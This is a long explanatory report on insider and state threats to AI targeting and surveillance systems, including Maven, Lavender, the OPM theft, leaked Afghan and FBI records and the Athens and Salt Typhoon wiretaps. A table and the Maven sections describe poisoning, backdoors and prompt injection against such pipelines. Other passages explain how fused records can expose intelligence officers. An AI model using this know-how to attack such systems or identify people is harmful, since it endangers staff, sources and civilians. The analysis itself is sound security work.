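# Insider and state compromise of AI targeting and surveillance systems

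## How AI targeting and surveillance systems work and where they can be compromised

An AI targeting system is software that fuses data from many sources and proposes people, places or objects for an armed force to strike. A surveillance system is the equipment, databases and software that a government uses to collect and analyse data about people. The two overlap considerably, because a phone call that an intelligence service records may later help put someone on a target list. Hostile states want to read the data in both kinds of system or influence what armies and intelligence services do with it. So do some insiders, people who misuse their legitimate access, including the staff of contractors and suppliers.

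Computer security specialists classify possible damage by whether a system loses secrecy, integrity or availability. A system loses secrecy when someone reads or copies its data or model without permission. It loses integrity when its data, model or output is wrong but people still rely on it, whether the cause is an attack or a mistake. It loses availability when users cannot reach all or part of it when they need it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of attacks on AI, uses much the same division, with "privacy" in place of secrecy. According to a summary from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic body, it also sorts attacks by the attacker's access and by how much the attacker knows about how a model learns.

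All of these losses can happen without an enemy's involvement. *Gaza*, a Human Rights Watch report on the Israeli military's digital tools, describes how the military itself put personal information and the surnames of the largest extended families in each block online, in the source code of an evacuation website.

Data in an AI targeting or surveillance system pass through a pipeline of collection, storage and fusion, model training, scoring or summarising, human review, and action. The attack surface is the set of points in this pipeline where an insider or outsider could read, change or block something.

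### A drone image in the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon's Maven Smart System is the best documented system of this kind. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, traces it to Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The data company Palantir is the main software contractor. The explainer draws on official demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents, news reports and a book of interviews by the journalist Katrina Manson, so much of what is publicly known about the system comes from what the Pentagon and Palantir chose to show.

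In 2024 Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 distinct data sources for its version of Maven, including drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a New York law and policy institute, adds commercial data brokers and social media to the list. The Pentagon controls its own drones but not what strangers post or what brokers sell, so an adversary might be able to get false material into the pipeline without breaking into anything. This is an inference from the list of sources, not a reported event.

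Maven then places the image on a single map with everything else known about the area. Analysts used to consult separate systems for this information, some of them through printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that they spent 97 percent of their time gathering the data and 3 percent analysing it. Combining the data removes that labour, but it also means that a thief with a well-placed Maven account may get much more than a thief inside one of the old systems could. Maven also tracks the rules for sharing intelligence with allies and automatically sends releasable material to partner networks, so a wrong or altered rule could send out the wrong material.

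The model that detects vehicles in the image was trained beforehand on examples. Engineers often train or adjust computer vision models on images from the field in which they will work, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US mapping and imagery agency, has produced such models for Maven. Commercial companies train language models on web text, books and code, and the Pentagon adopts them afterwards. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, set out a plan to adopt commercial models and customise them with the department's own data.

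Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker had objected to this approach in a 2024 paper for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. They argued that adversaries can manipulate public data to plant malicious examples in a commercial model's training data, as Defense One reported in *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense*. The Pentagon does protect the later step of customising a model. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, says that the department cannot train a model on classified data with computing power from commercial data centres, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. But using secure computers for customising does not remove any malicious material that entered the model years earlier.

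Maven's history shows how hard it can be to maintain provenance, a verifiable record of where data or a model came from and who changed it. Google built early algorithms for the project but announced its withdrawal in 2018 after employees protested. According to the national-security publication Lawfare, the Maven team kept using those algorithms after Google's contract ended in 2019, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

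The vision model classifies the vehicle on the road and attaches a confidence score, as the website Vision of Humanity describes, and the user sees a yellow box around the vehicle on the screen. In 2024, Maven's algorithms reportedly identified a tank correctly about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent of the time in snow, according to the Brennan Center. CSIS describes dramatic improvement in the system as a whole since then but gives no newer accuracy figure. Error rates of that size matter for security as well as safety, because a deliberate fault would be hard to tell from an ordinary one.

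Language models can then look for patterns over time in thousands of such detections and suggest courses of action in plain English. One Palantir tool lets users analyse documents they upload. In March 2026 the company showed detections from an outside AI system flowing into Maven, where AI agents could query them. Because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it analyses as text, every new channel of this sort is also a place where someone might insert an instruction.

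Human analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating the labels. A user who accepts the vehicle as a target can compare nearby aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the attack from the same screen and watch the result. The software can then go through the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Because each round's output feeds into the next, an undetected error may recur.

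### The war in Iran and Maven's growth

The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026. According to CSIS, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. These strike counts don't measure how many of the targets Maven had proposed or how long anyone looked at each.

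On the first day, a US cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, Central Command's preliminary assessment was that intelligence maps had not been updated to show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school, and that it had been put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told *The New York Times* that the likely cause was human error, not new technology, and Klare says AI's role is unclear. Whether or not AI was to blame, a stored record was wrong, and the error passed every later stage, including human review. Nobody has suggested sabotage, but a state that altered such a record would be aiming for the same result, and the strike suggests that later checks cannot be relied on to stop it.

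The number of people with access to Maven has grown very fast. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. According to Harper's report, Mazol put the figure at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps has told its organisations to give authorised personnel at every level their own accounts from October 1. An anonymous source told Vincent of "unfettered access" to the unclassified, secret and top secret versions. But the official message limits people to the networks on which they already have permission, so not every user can necessarily see everything. It also describes the platform as government-owned and contractor-operated, so contractor staff are possible insiders too.

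Maven accounts also give access to more than they once did. According to Defense One, Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems and is expanding to cover logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgets. Stanley wants it to help plan operations using a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. A spy who stole that picture might learn how long the United States can keep fighting, though nothing about the next target. Allies are joining too. Poland signed a contract for the software in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

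Relying on one system instead of nine makes availability a larger worry. In 2026 a contract dispute threatened part of Maven without any attacker being involved. Maven's language tools had run on Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, which obliges Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from their work for the department. Emil Michael, the undersecretary in charge of research, conceded that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch to another model inside classified systems.

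### Lavender and the intercepted calls

Reporting on Israel lets readers follow a phone call in the same way, but the evidence is different. It consists of anonymous officers' accounts and leaked documents, set against official denials.

Unit 8200 is Israel's counterpart to the US National Security Agency. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, an August 2025 investigation with the Hebrew site Local Call and the Guardian, found that the unit had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' calls to Azure, Microsoft's commercial cloud. The investigation drew on internal Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The documents suggest that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, but it is unclear how much of it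 belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the stored calls to plan airstrikes. Some in the unit had disliked keeping sensitive material abroad.

Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians through its services. The Israeli military denied that the company had worked with it on storing or processing data. Microsoft then opened a formal review through an outside law firm and pointed out that its terms of service prohibit such surveillance (Microsoft, 2025). In September its president wrote to employees that the review had found evidence for elements of the reporting, including the military's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, and that the company had disabled specified services. According to that letter, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), the reviewers examined Microsoft's business records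 but not the customer's files. The letter therefore confirms the storage and the AI services, but not what the recordings contained or how anyone used them. It also shows that a cloud supplier can decide on its own to remove part of an intelligence service's system.

Software next turns the call into text. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, cites an Israeli intelligence officer who said that the military uses Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, which analysts can then cross-check with the military's own targeting systems. An Arabic speaker is supposed to check the translations, but one officer had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations into Hebrew. Checking the original audio takes an extra step. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like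 tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reported in March 2025 that commanders can now read translated intercepts without going through the unit's language staff. It also reported that the unit was training a large language model on some 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepts, though it was unclear whether anyone had used the model. Tampering with the stored calls could therefore corrupt both the evidence about people and a model trained partly on that evidence.

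The scoring stage is the most contested. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relied on six Israeli intelligence officers, who described a program that rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. At its peak it marked 37,000 people. The sources said that after officers checked a sample of several hundred and found about 90 percent correct, the army let them adopt the results without looking at the underlying intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, to confirm that the target was a man. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked, but this is a rough estimate because the army moved the threshold with the demand for targets. A source from the team that trained the program said the training examples of "Hamas operatives" had included civil defence workers.

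The military rejects nearly all of this. In a statement that the Guardian printed in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that no AI system predicts whether a person is a terrorist. In a longer account, IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, it says that an analyst must examine each case independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target and a commander decides on the strike. It says the same of Habsora, a related tool that suggests buildings and other objects as targets.

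The official text sets out what the rules require, while the six officers described what people did in the first weeks of a war, so the text can neither confirm nor refute their account. Outsiders cannot check the officers' figures either. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four of the military's digital tools in Gaza used faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence institute RUSI, reports no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use. If the officers are right, the labels in the training data and the threshold largely determined who was on the list, so someone with authority over either could change the list without breaking into the software.

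### Where each danger enters

Theft and insider misuse are much older than AI, but the other dangers in the table arise from how models learn and process input. A dossier is a file that combines many facts about one person, such as the security-clearance investigation files that hackers stole from the US Office of Personnel Management in a breach disclosed in 2015.

| Danger | What happens | Stage | Property lost | Possible harm |
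|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of dossiers | An outsider or insider copies files on individuals | Storage and fusion | Secrecy | A hostile state identifies, tracks or blackmails officials, informants or people under surveillance |
| Data poisoning | Someone places corrupted material in the data a model learns from or looks things up in | Collection and training; summarising, if the model consults stored documents | Integrity | The model mislabels objects or gives the wrong people high ratings |
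| Backdoor | Someone gives a model hidden behaviour that appears only with a particular input, the trigger | Training or supply; the effect comes at scoring or summarising | Integrity | The model does well in tests and fails when the attacker chooses |
| Prompt injection | A language model treats text inside its reading material as an instruction | Summarising | Integrity; secrecy too, if the model can send data out | A false summary reaches the reviewer, or private data leave the system |
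| Insider misuse | Someone with legitimate access copies, alters or deletes data, or changes a setting | Any | Any of the three | Target lists leak, a threshold moves, or a service stops |

The table has no separate row for human review because poisoning, backdoors and most prompt injection lead to a wrong strike or arrest only if a reviewer accepts the model's output. Theft causes harm regardless of how careful reviewers are.

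Public evidence on these dangers comes in four forms, each more useful for some questions than others. A case report, such as a court file or a press investigation, can establish that something happened at least once to a real system, but victims and attackers both have reasons to keep quiet about other cases. Experiments let researchers measure how well an attack works on a model and under conditions they choose, but don't show whether anyone has done the same to a fielded system. An audit finds weaknesses in a particular system on a particular date. When the US Army warned in 2025 that a battlefield communications system was a "black box", for example, it was reporting missing controls, not a break-in. A statistical estimate starts from the base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases, and is the only one of the four that directly measures how likely a breach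 is. It is also the easiest to get wrong, because someone has to decide which past cases are comparable, and undetected breaches are missing from the count.

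## Stolen and leaked personnel files

Governments keep files on their own staff, and on foreigners who have worked for them, mostly for administrative reasons such as pay, security clearances and visas. These files can name the people who run AI targeting and surveillance systems, although few are stored in such systems, and a foreign intelligence service that steals them can load them into its own surveillance system. The aftermath of these thefts can also be traced over an unusually long period, because the best known one, from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), happened more than ten years ago.

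### The theft from the Office of Personnel Management

OPM is the US government's central personnel agency, and at the time of the theft it also handled background investigations for most federal agencies. Anyone who needs a security clearance fills in a 127-page form, the SF-86. *OPM Data Breach* (Christensen, 2015), a note for Congress's research staff, lists what the form requires: ten years of homes and jobs, foreign contacts and travel, a spouse's Social Security number, arrests, drug use, debts and, with some exceptions, seven years of mental health treatment. Investigators then interview relatives, colleagues and neighbours and may pull credit and court records. A file can also include income tax returns and polygraph results.

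Some of the stolen files were much thinner than a clearance file, because OPM used an eight-page form for low-risk jobs and an 11-page form for positions of public trust. Christensen wrote in July 2015 that it was unclear whether the hackers had also taken the investigators' own records. OPM's public account, *Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025), confirms that some of the stolen records included findings from interviews, but it doesn't mention polygraph results.

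The fullest history of the theft is the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a 241-page report by the staff of the committee's Republican majority. A summary of the report in the government-technology publication Nextgov, *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016), dates the attackers' entry into OPM's network to July 2012. OPM learned of an intruder only on March 20, 2014, when the government's computer emergency team warned that data were leaving the network. The agency decided to watch the intruder rather than act at once. It lost material that included manuals describing its systems.

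Two hackers had broken in, and OPM was watching only one of them. Krebs on Security (2016), a cybersecurity news site, sets out the report's timeline. On May 7, 2014, the second hacker logged in with credentials belonging to KeyPoint, a background-check contractor, and installed malware. On May 27, after the first hacker had come close to the clearance files, OPM removed that hacker in an operation it called the "Big Bang". The second hacker remained in the network and copied the clearance files in July and August, 4.2 million personnel records from a connected Department of the Interior data centre in December, and the fingerprints in late March 2015. OPM found the first sign of the second hacker on April 15, 2015, more than eleven months after the KeyPoint login.

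This case is hard to classify as either an outside attack or insider misuse because an outsider used a KeyPoint login that had legitimate access. Any check based only on account permissions would have allowed the activity.

OPM says the stolen investigation files contained the Social Security numbers of 21.5 million people. Of these, 19.7 million had applied for an investigation, and the other 1.8 million were mostly applicants' spouses or partners. The personnel records covered 4.2 million people, of whom 3.6 million were also in the investigation files. This brings the total to 22.1 million, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported from OPM's press secretary. OPM first said that 1.1 million people's fingerprints had been stolen. It raised the figure to 5.6 million in September 2015 because officials had found archived records that nobody had analysed (OPM, 2015). OPM had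 known about the breach for months when it published the first fingerprint count, which was too low by a factor of five.

The committee's staff concluded that the country would never know with certainty everything the hackers took. According to Nextgov, OPM began logging traffic in and out of its background investigation system only in March 2014.

### The warnings and the attribution to China

The inspector general of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had been reporting serious security weaknesses at the agency since fiscal year 2007. The office's head of audits told Congress about the most recent ones in *Statement of Michael R. Esser* (Esser, 2015). In fiscal year 2014, 11 of OPM's 47 major systems were running without a valid security authorisation, and two of the 11 belonged to the office in charge of background investigations. The inspector general recommended that OPM's director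 consider shutting such systems down, but OPM shut down none of them. The agency also lacked an accurate list of its servers and databases. None of the 47 systems required users to log in with an identity card as well as a password, although the White House budget office had told agencies to require this by the start of fiscal year 2012.

OPM also spent very little on cybersecurity. Its budget for fiscal year 2015 was $7 million, the smallest of the 24 agencies in the House committee's tables and about 33 cents for each person in the stolen investigation files. It had spent the same amount in each of the previous two years. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, says OPM's leaders reportedly ignored their director of IT security operations, who had recommended a particular security product after the March 2014 discovery.

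The committee concluded that OPM could have prevented the breach. In its detailed findings, it claimed more narrowly that basic controls could have "significantly delayed, potentially prevented, or significantly mitigated" the theft, and that a second login factor for remote users would have kept the intruder from coming back. The narrower claim is easier to accept, since a state that had already spent two years on this target might well have looked for another way in. Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, refused to endorse the report because he thought it let contractors off too lightly, given that the hackers had used a contractor's credentials. OPM replied that it had since made all users log in with two forms of identification. A different agency later took over the background investigation systems, and in 2024 GAO, Congress's audit office, found that that agency too had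 only partly put the required privacy controls in place.

The attackers' identity is less certain than most retellings suggest. The committee's staff judged that a group called Axiom was likely responsible for the breach found in March 2014, and a group called Deep Panda for the breaches found in 2015. According to Federal News Network, they based this on the malware and on similarities to earlier hacks. Private security firms have tied both groups to China, but the committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, said the report did not try to name a country.

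In June 2015 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, called China the "leading suspect" in the breach of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management*. Chinese officials replied that such speculation was neither responsible nor scientific. Nobody had found genuine OPM records for sale on criminal markets, which fits espionage better than fraud. The public case rests on technical resemblance, the absence of any criminal use and the word of officials who had seen more than they could publish. This evidence makes China the most probable culprit, though outsiders cannot check what the officials saw, which is the most important part of the case.

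### What the stolen files gave away

After the breach, OPM's director resigned and the government arranged identity monitoring for the victims. Douglas Wise, a former deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, has said that the intelligence agencies assessed the damage and then changed how they screened applicants, because they feared that China had learned what American screeners look for and could coach its agents to match. None of these responses shows that anyone used a stolen file against a particular person.

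The best known report of such harm concerns Beijing. In September 2015 current and former officials told *The Washington Post* that the CIA had pulled a number of officers from the US embassy there. HeraldNet republished the story as *CIA pulled officers from Beijing after breach of federal personnel records*. A US official told CNNMoney (2015) much the same. All the sources were anonymous, the CIA declined to comment and Reuters could not immediately confirm the story. The officials described the withdrawal as a precaution. If they were right, the withdrawal shows what the CIA feared China could work out from the records, but not whether China had done so.

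The CIA feared that the theft could expose its officers by elimination, even though their records were not in the stolen files. OPM held background checks for State Department employees, while the CIA ran checks on its own people. Anyone with a list of embassy staff could cross off each name that had an OPM file and look more closely at whoever was left. In a hypothetical embassy with 300 American staff, 270 of whom appeared in the stolen files, a counter-intelligence service could focus on the remaining 30.

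Elimination only produces suspects. OPM says that people it investigated before 2000 are less likely to be in the stolen data, so a diplomat with a long career might also be among the 30. A second set of records, such as travel data, could help narrow the list. If it shows that five of the 30 kept flying to cities where Chinese officials were posted, the service has a shortlist it could not have produced from the staff list or the travel data alone.

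A fused file does more harm than its parts because the records together can reveal a fact that none of them contains, even if each is dull and some are public. Joining records requires details that appear in more than one set, such as a name and a date of birth, and the OPM files were full of these. A thief inside a system such as Maven would find the records already joined. Data minimisation, the practice of collecting and keeping less data, is meant to limit this harm.

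*China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*, a 2020 Foreign Policy article, cites three former US officials who said that from around 2013 Chinese intelligence was quickly identifying undercover CIA officers who flew into African and European countries. In some cases the surveillance began as soon as an officer had cleared passport control. CIA officials came to believe that Chinese services had combed through stolen travel, health and personnel records together, where the agency might once have looked for a traitor. The article also reports that by about 2010 China had built databases of flights and passengers, and that it had stolen biometric data from Bangkok's international airport.

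The hackers copied OPM's clearance files in July and August 2014, about a year after the pattern in this account began, so those files cannot explain the first exposures. Other OPM data might, because attackers had been in the network since July 2012, and without logs nobody can say what they took in that time. The article is therefore fair evidence, from several unnamed former officials, that combined data exposed CIA officers. It is much weaker evidence that this data included OPM's files at the start, although readers often take it as proof of what the OPM theft did.

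Opinions differ on how much the clearance files added later. Clapper told senators that the breach was "a gift that's going to keep on giving for years". A Council on Foreign Relations commentary argued that an unnoticed theft would have been the worst case, because agencies that know what is missing can limit the damage. Duyane Norman, a former senior CIA official, told Foreign Policy that officers already assumed they had to rely on tradecraft, not the secrecy of their cover, for protection. The last two points have some force for officers who can change posts or methods, but less for a translator or junior clerk whose debts and relatives abroad are now listed in a foreign database.

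The hackers may also have changed data. Someone in the intelligence community asked Krebs on Security whether intruders who had gone unnoticed for so long could have granted clearances to their own agents. The Congressional Research Service reported in July 2015 that there was no evidence of any alteration, but the hacked agency kept few logs and would have had little evidence even if data had been altered.

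### Why fingerprints are a permanent loss

After the OPM breach, the government could replace stolen passwords and Social Security numbers, but not fingerprints. Suppose a person gives fingerprints for a clearance at 25, under a real name, and travels abroad at 40 under a false one. If the host country's intelligence service holds the stolen set, it can search for a match to the prints scanned at the border and recover the real name, however good the false passport is. CNNMoney reported that advances in biometrics had already made it hard for the CIA to send people into China under another identity before the breach.

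The method works only if the stolen prints are clear enough to match and the traveller is among the 5.6 million, who make up about a quarter of the people in the investigation files. In September 2015 OPM reported that federal experts considered the ability to misuse the prints limited for the time being, though it might grow as technology changed. OPM's statements do not describe an actual match. The danger from stolen fingerprints lasts unusually long. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the OPM data as a whole would stay useful to China until the people in it "age off". US counter-intelligence officials reprinted his remark in ODNI's *Cyber Aware Case Study*.

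The Taliban's capture of biometric devices in 2021 raised the same problem for Afghans who had worked with Western forces, some of whom also faced a risk from an email.

### The British list of Afghan applicants

In February 2022 a British official sent a spreadsheet outside the government's authorised systems, with no intent to misuse it and apparently without realising how much it contained. The defence secretary, John Healey, told Parliament in July 2025 that it held details of 18,714 people who had applied to move to the United Kingdom under schemes for Afghans who had worked with British forces. It also included information about some applicants' relatives. Journalists later reported that it named more than 100 British officials, including special forces personnel and intelligence officers.

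The Ministry of Defence did not notice the leak for about 18 months, until someone posted part of the list on Facebook in August 2023. On September 1 the High Court granted a superinjunction, an order that forbids people to publish certain information or reveal that the order exists. It stayed in force until July 15, 2025. In the meantime the government secretly set up a new route to bring some of the people on the list to Britain.

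The argument for secrecy was that the Taliban might not have the list, and that publicity would send them looking for it. But secrecy also meant that most people on the list did not know they had a reason to hide or change their phone numbers, and that Parliament could not question the policy or its cost. Martin Chamberlain, the judge who ended the order, had warned of a "scrutiny vacuum".

The order ended after the government received a review by Paul Rimmer, a former deputy chief of Defence Intelligence. Rimmer found little evidence that the Taliban were planning a campaign of revenge against former officials and soldiers. The Taliban had inherited plenty of data from the previous Afghan government, so they could already find them if they wanted to. Rimmer thought the Taliban were unlikely to target someone just for being on the list, and suggested that the secrecy and the special relocation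 route might have made the list seem more valuable.

Afghans on the list have given a different account. The charity Refugee Legal Support, working with researchers at two British universities, surveyed people affected by the leak and submitted the results to the House of Commons Defence Committee in autumn 2025. Of some 230 respondents whom the ministry had told about their exposure, nearly 50 said a relative or colleague had been killed because of it. Many more reported threats.

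The survey cannot settle the matter, because people who had suffered were more likely to answer and few of them could know how the attackers had found their victims. Rimmer's review is limited because it judged the Taliban's probable intentions from outside Afghanistan, where killings are hard to document. Both can be partly right, since Rimmer asked how much the list added to the danger people already faced, while the respondents described the danger itself.

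Even if the Taliban already had data on these people, the spreadsheet could have added to it. An old army payroll could show that someone had served as a soldier. The spreadsheet could show that the same person had asked Britain for help, along with contact details from early 2022 and sometimes the names of relatives. For someone who had moved house and kept quiet about the past, the spreadsheet might matter much more than the payroll. How much more would depend on whether the Taliban obtained the full list and how out of date it was by then, and the public evidence on both points is weak.

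### The FBI and Pentagon records of 2026

On September 22, 2026, the FBI was investigating a claim by the hacking group ShinyHunters that it had stolen sensitive personnel data from the bureau (Sabin, 2026, *FBI investigating claims that a major cybercrime group stole sensitive personnel data*). The group claimed to have two to three terabytes of data (Washenko, 2026, *ShinyHunters hackers claim to have 2-3TB of sensitive information about FBI employees*). It released about 5,000 records as proof and defaced the bureau's recruitment site. The records covered applicants as well as employees, and the group said its aim was coercion, not ransom (Tech Times UK, 2026, *FBI Hack Exposed Agents' Home Addresses And Family Details*).

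The figure for the amount of data stolen came from the group itself. The evidence for the contents is better, because journalists examined some of the data. Reuters found names, home addresses, Social Security numbers and job details. *Stolen FBI data reveals employees’ roles in intelligence and surveillance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the exposed employees include analysts who work on China, Russia and electronic surveillance.

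Those job details distinguish the FBI data from the OPM files. After the OPM theft, a foreign service had to identify intelligence officers by elimination. With the FBI data, it could read what some employees do. ShinyHunters is a criminal group, but a state could buy or steal the data from it, or download whatever it publishes. The state would then know which employees work on electronic surveillance and where they live. It could try to recruit or threaten someone with legitimate access to a surveillance system, and so get into the system without hacking it.

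The Pentagon's exposure became public in the same week. The most detailed account is *FBI and Pentagon Staff Records Exposed in Breaches Disclosed Days Apart* (2026) by YAC News, a small campaigning outlet whose main figures come from the Pentagon's letter to the victims and from a defence official. The Defense Manpower Data Center keeps more than 60 million records on troops, civilian staff, contractors, retirees and families, and links people to the cards they use to enter bases and log in to networks. Between October 2025 and July 2026, "a small number of unauthorized users" accessed unencrypted files on one of its servers. The files covered 2.76 million living people and 294,000 who had died, or about one in twenty of the centre's records.

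Each record held a Social Security number and at least one other item, such as a name, contact details or the code for a person's military job. A job code is of little use to a fraudster, but a foreign army could use it to find people with a particular speciality. The centre found the flaw on July 16 and dated its letter September 18, 64 days later. The official's statement confirms that outsiders had access to the files but does not identify them or establish how much they copied.

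### Why harm is hard to trace to one breach

The Pentagon files were open to intruders during the first months of the US war with Iran. After the war began, according to YAC News, hackers linked to Iran sent threatening messages to American troops in the Gulf. They also posted a list that they said gave the names and phone numbers of 2,379 Marines. The overlap in time does not show that the hackers got this information from the Pentagon files, because names and phone numbers also leak from telephone companies, apps and data brokers.

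To tie a harm to one theft, an investigator needs something that only the stolen dataset contained. A distinctive misspelling might be enough, or a fictitious person whom the owner had added as a marker. Most cases lack such evidence. The same person may be in an OPM file, a health insurer's records and an airline's passenger list, and once someone has merged them, the result looks much the same whichever source supplied a given line. Each theft seems to matter less as the merged file becomes more complete, even if it helped to build that file.

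Delay makes it harder to link an officer's exposure to a particular breach. An intelligence service may keep a clearance file for years before the person in it becomes interesting, and by then there will have been other breaches. Both sides also have reasons to keep quiet. An agency that announces that an officer has been exposed confirms the officer's identity to anyone still guessing, and the service that used the data doesn't want to reveal how. Officials in Washington suspected, for example, that China had passed OPM data to Russia, whose intelligence service had picked out CIA officers at the Moscow embassy. But those officials also thought the Russians had noticed that CIA officers were paid differently from real diplomats, and the Russians may not have needed stolen files to notice that.

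A lack of reported harm after a breach is only weak evidence that nobody was harmed. If someone is later exposed, that is also weak evidence that a particular breach was the cause. Statistics on the frequency and size of breaches don't resolve this uncertainty, because they count the people whose records were lost, not the people who suffered as a result.

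## Break-ins at wiretap, intelligence and command systems

A foreign service can use stolen personnel files to find the people who run surveillance. If it breaks into a surveillance system, it can also learn whom they are watching. The publicly known break-ins of this kind hit wiretap equipment, police and intelligence databases, and a military cloud. None of the public accounts mentions an attack on an AI model, but AI targeting systems rely on much the same material, such as intercepted calls and radar feeds.

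### What a wiretap facility offers an intruder

A lawful interception system is the part of a telephone or internet network that lets authorities monitor a target under a legal order. In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires telephone companies to have one. After a judge approves a tap, the company enters the target's number, and its equipment sends the police a copy of the calls or a record of the numbers involved.

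An intruder who reads the list of monitored numbers learns whom the authorities suspect. A foreign intelligence service could look for its own agents on the list, then withdraw any whose phones are tapped or have them mislead the listeners. An agent whose number is missing is probably safe for now, and knowing that may be just as useful.

An intruder who can add numbers to a wiretap system's target list can listen to calls on those numbers. Engineers designed the equipment so that targets would not notice a tap, and phone companies usually tell only a few employees about the taps on their network. This secrecy protects police investigations, but it also means that few people can spot a tap that no judge approved.

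In 2000 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, declined to consider wiretapping requirements in its work, partly because added complexity tends to make communications less secure. Police forces answer that a court order is worthless if the company cannot carry it out. How much risk a wiretap facility adds depends largely on whether an intruder who has already broken into a telephone network could get the same information without it.

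### The Athens wiretapping of 2004 and 2005

In 2004 someone secretly installed software in four exchanges belonging to Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator. The intruders relied heavily on the exchanges' built-in wiretapping function, and tapped about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister, several ministers, the mayor of Athens and an employee of the US embassy. The best technical account is *The Athens Affair* (2007), by the computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

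The Swedish company Ericsson made the exchanges. A software upgrade in 2003 had added the components that copy calls for the police, but Vodafone had not bought the separate program that authorised staff would use to order and track taps. The intruders' software used the copying components directly. When a target was on the phone, the exchange sent a copy of the conversation to a prepaid mobile phone that the intruders controlled.

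The taps were discovered after a faulty update to the intruders' software in January 2005 stopped some customers' text messages from arriving. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate, and in early March Ericsson reported finding unauthorised code. Vodafone's chief executive had the code removed almost at once. This ended the tapping but also warned the intruders, giving them time to switch off their phones before the police could locate them. Vodafone later lost access logs in a server upgrade and destroyed visitor books under its normal retention rules, so investigators lost much of the evidence about who had been in the system or the building.

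A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million in 2006. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former US embassy official. That year the journalist James Bamford also reported in The Intercept, drawing partly on former intelligence officials, that the US National Security Agency had helped set up the taps for the 2004 Olympics with Greek consent and then kept them running. The warrant and Bamford's report make American involvement plausible, but no court has tested the evidence. It is also unknown whether an insider at Vodafone or Ericsson helped, though whoever wrote the code knew the exchanges extremely well.

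The case supports the engineers' warning. Without the copying components, the intruders would have had to build their own wiretap system inside the exchanges, which would have been much harder to write and hide.

### The Salt Typhoon intrusions

Salt Typhoon is security researchers' name for a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state. In 2024 investigators concluded that the group had broken into telephone networks around the world, including systems that handle lawful interception, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers*. Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the ‘Sophisticated’ Hack of Its Surveillance System* lists Verizon, AT&T and Lumen among the victims.

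The US government confirmed much more about this case than about most of the others in this section. In a joint statement in November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, said hackers affiliated with China had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They said the hackers had also copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests from US law enforcement. In December a White House official, Anne Neuberger, said nine American companies had been affected. China denied involvement.

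*The New York Times* reported in November 2024, citing unnamed officials, that the hackers had a nearly complete list of the phone numbers the Justice Department was wiretapping. The official statement confirms that they copied some information of this kind, but not how much.

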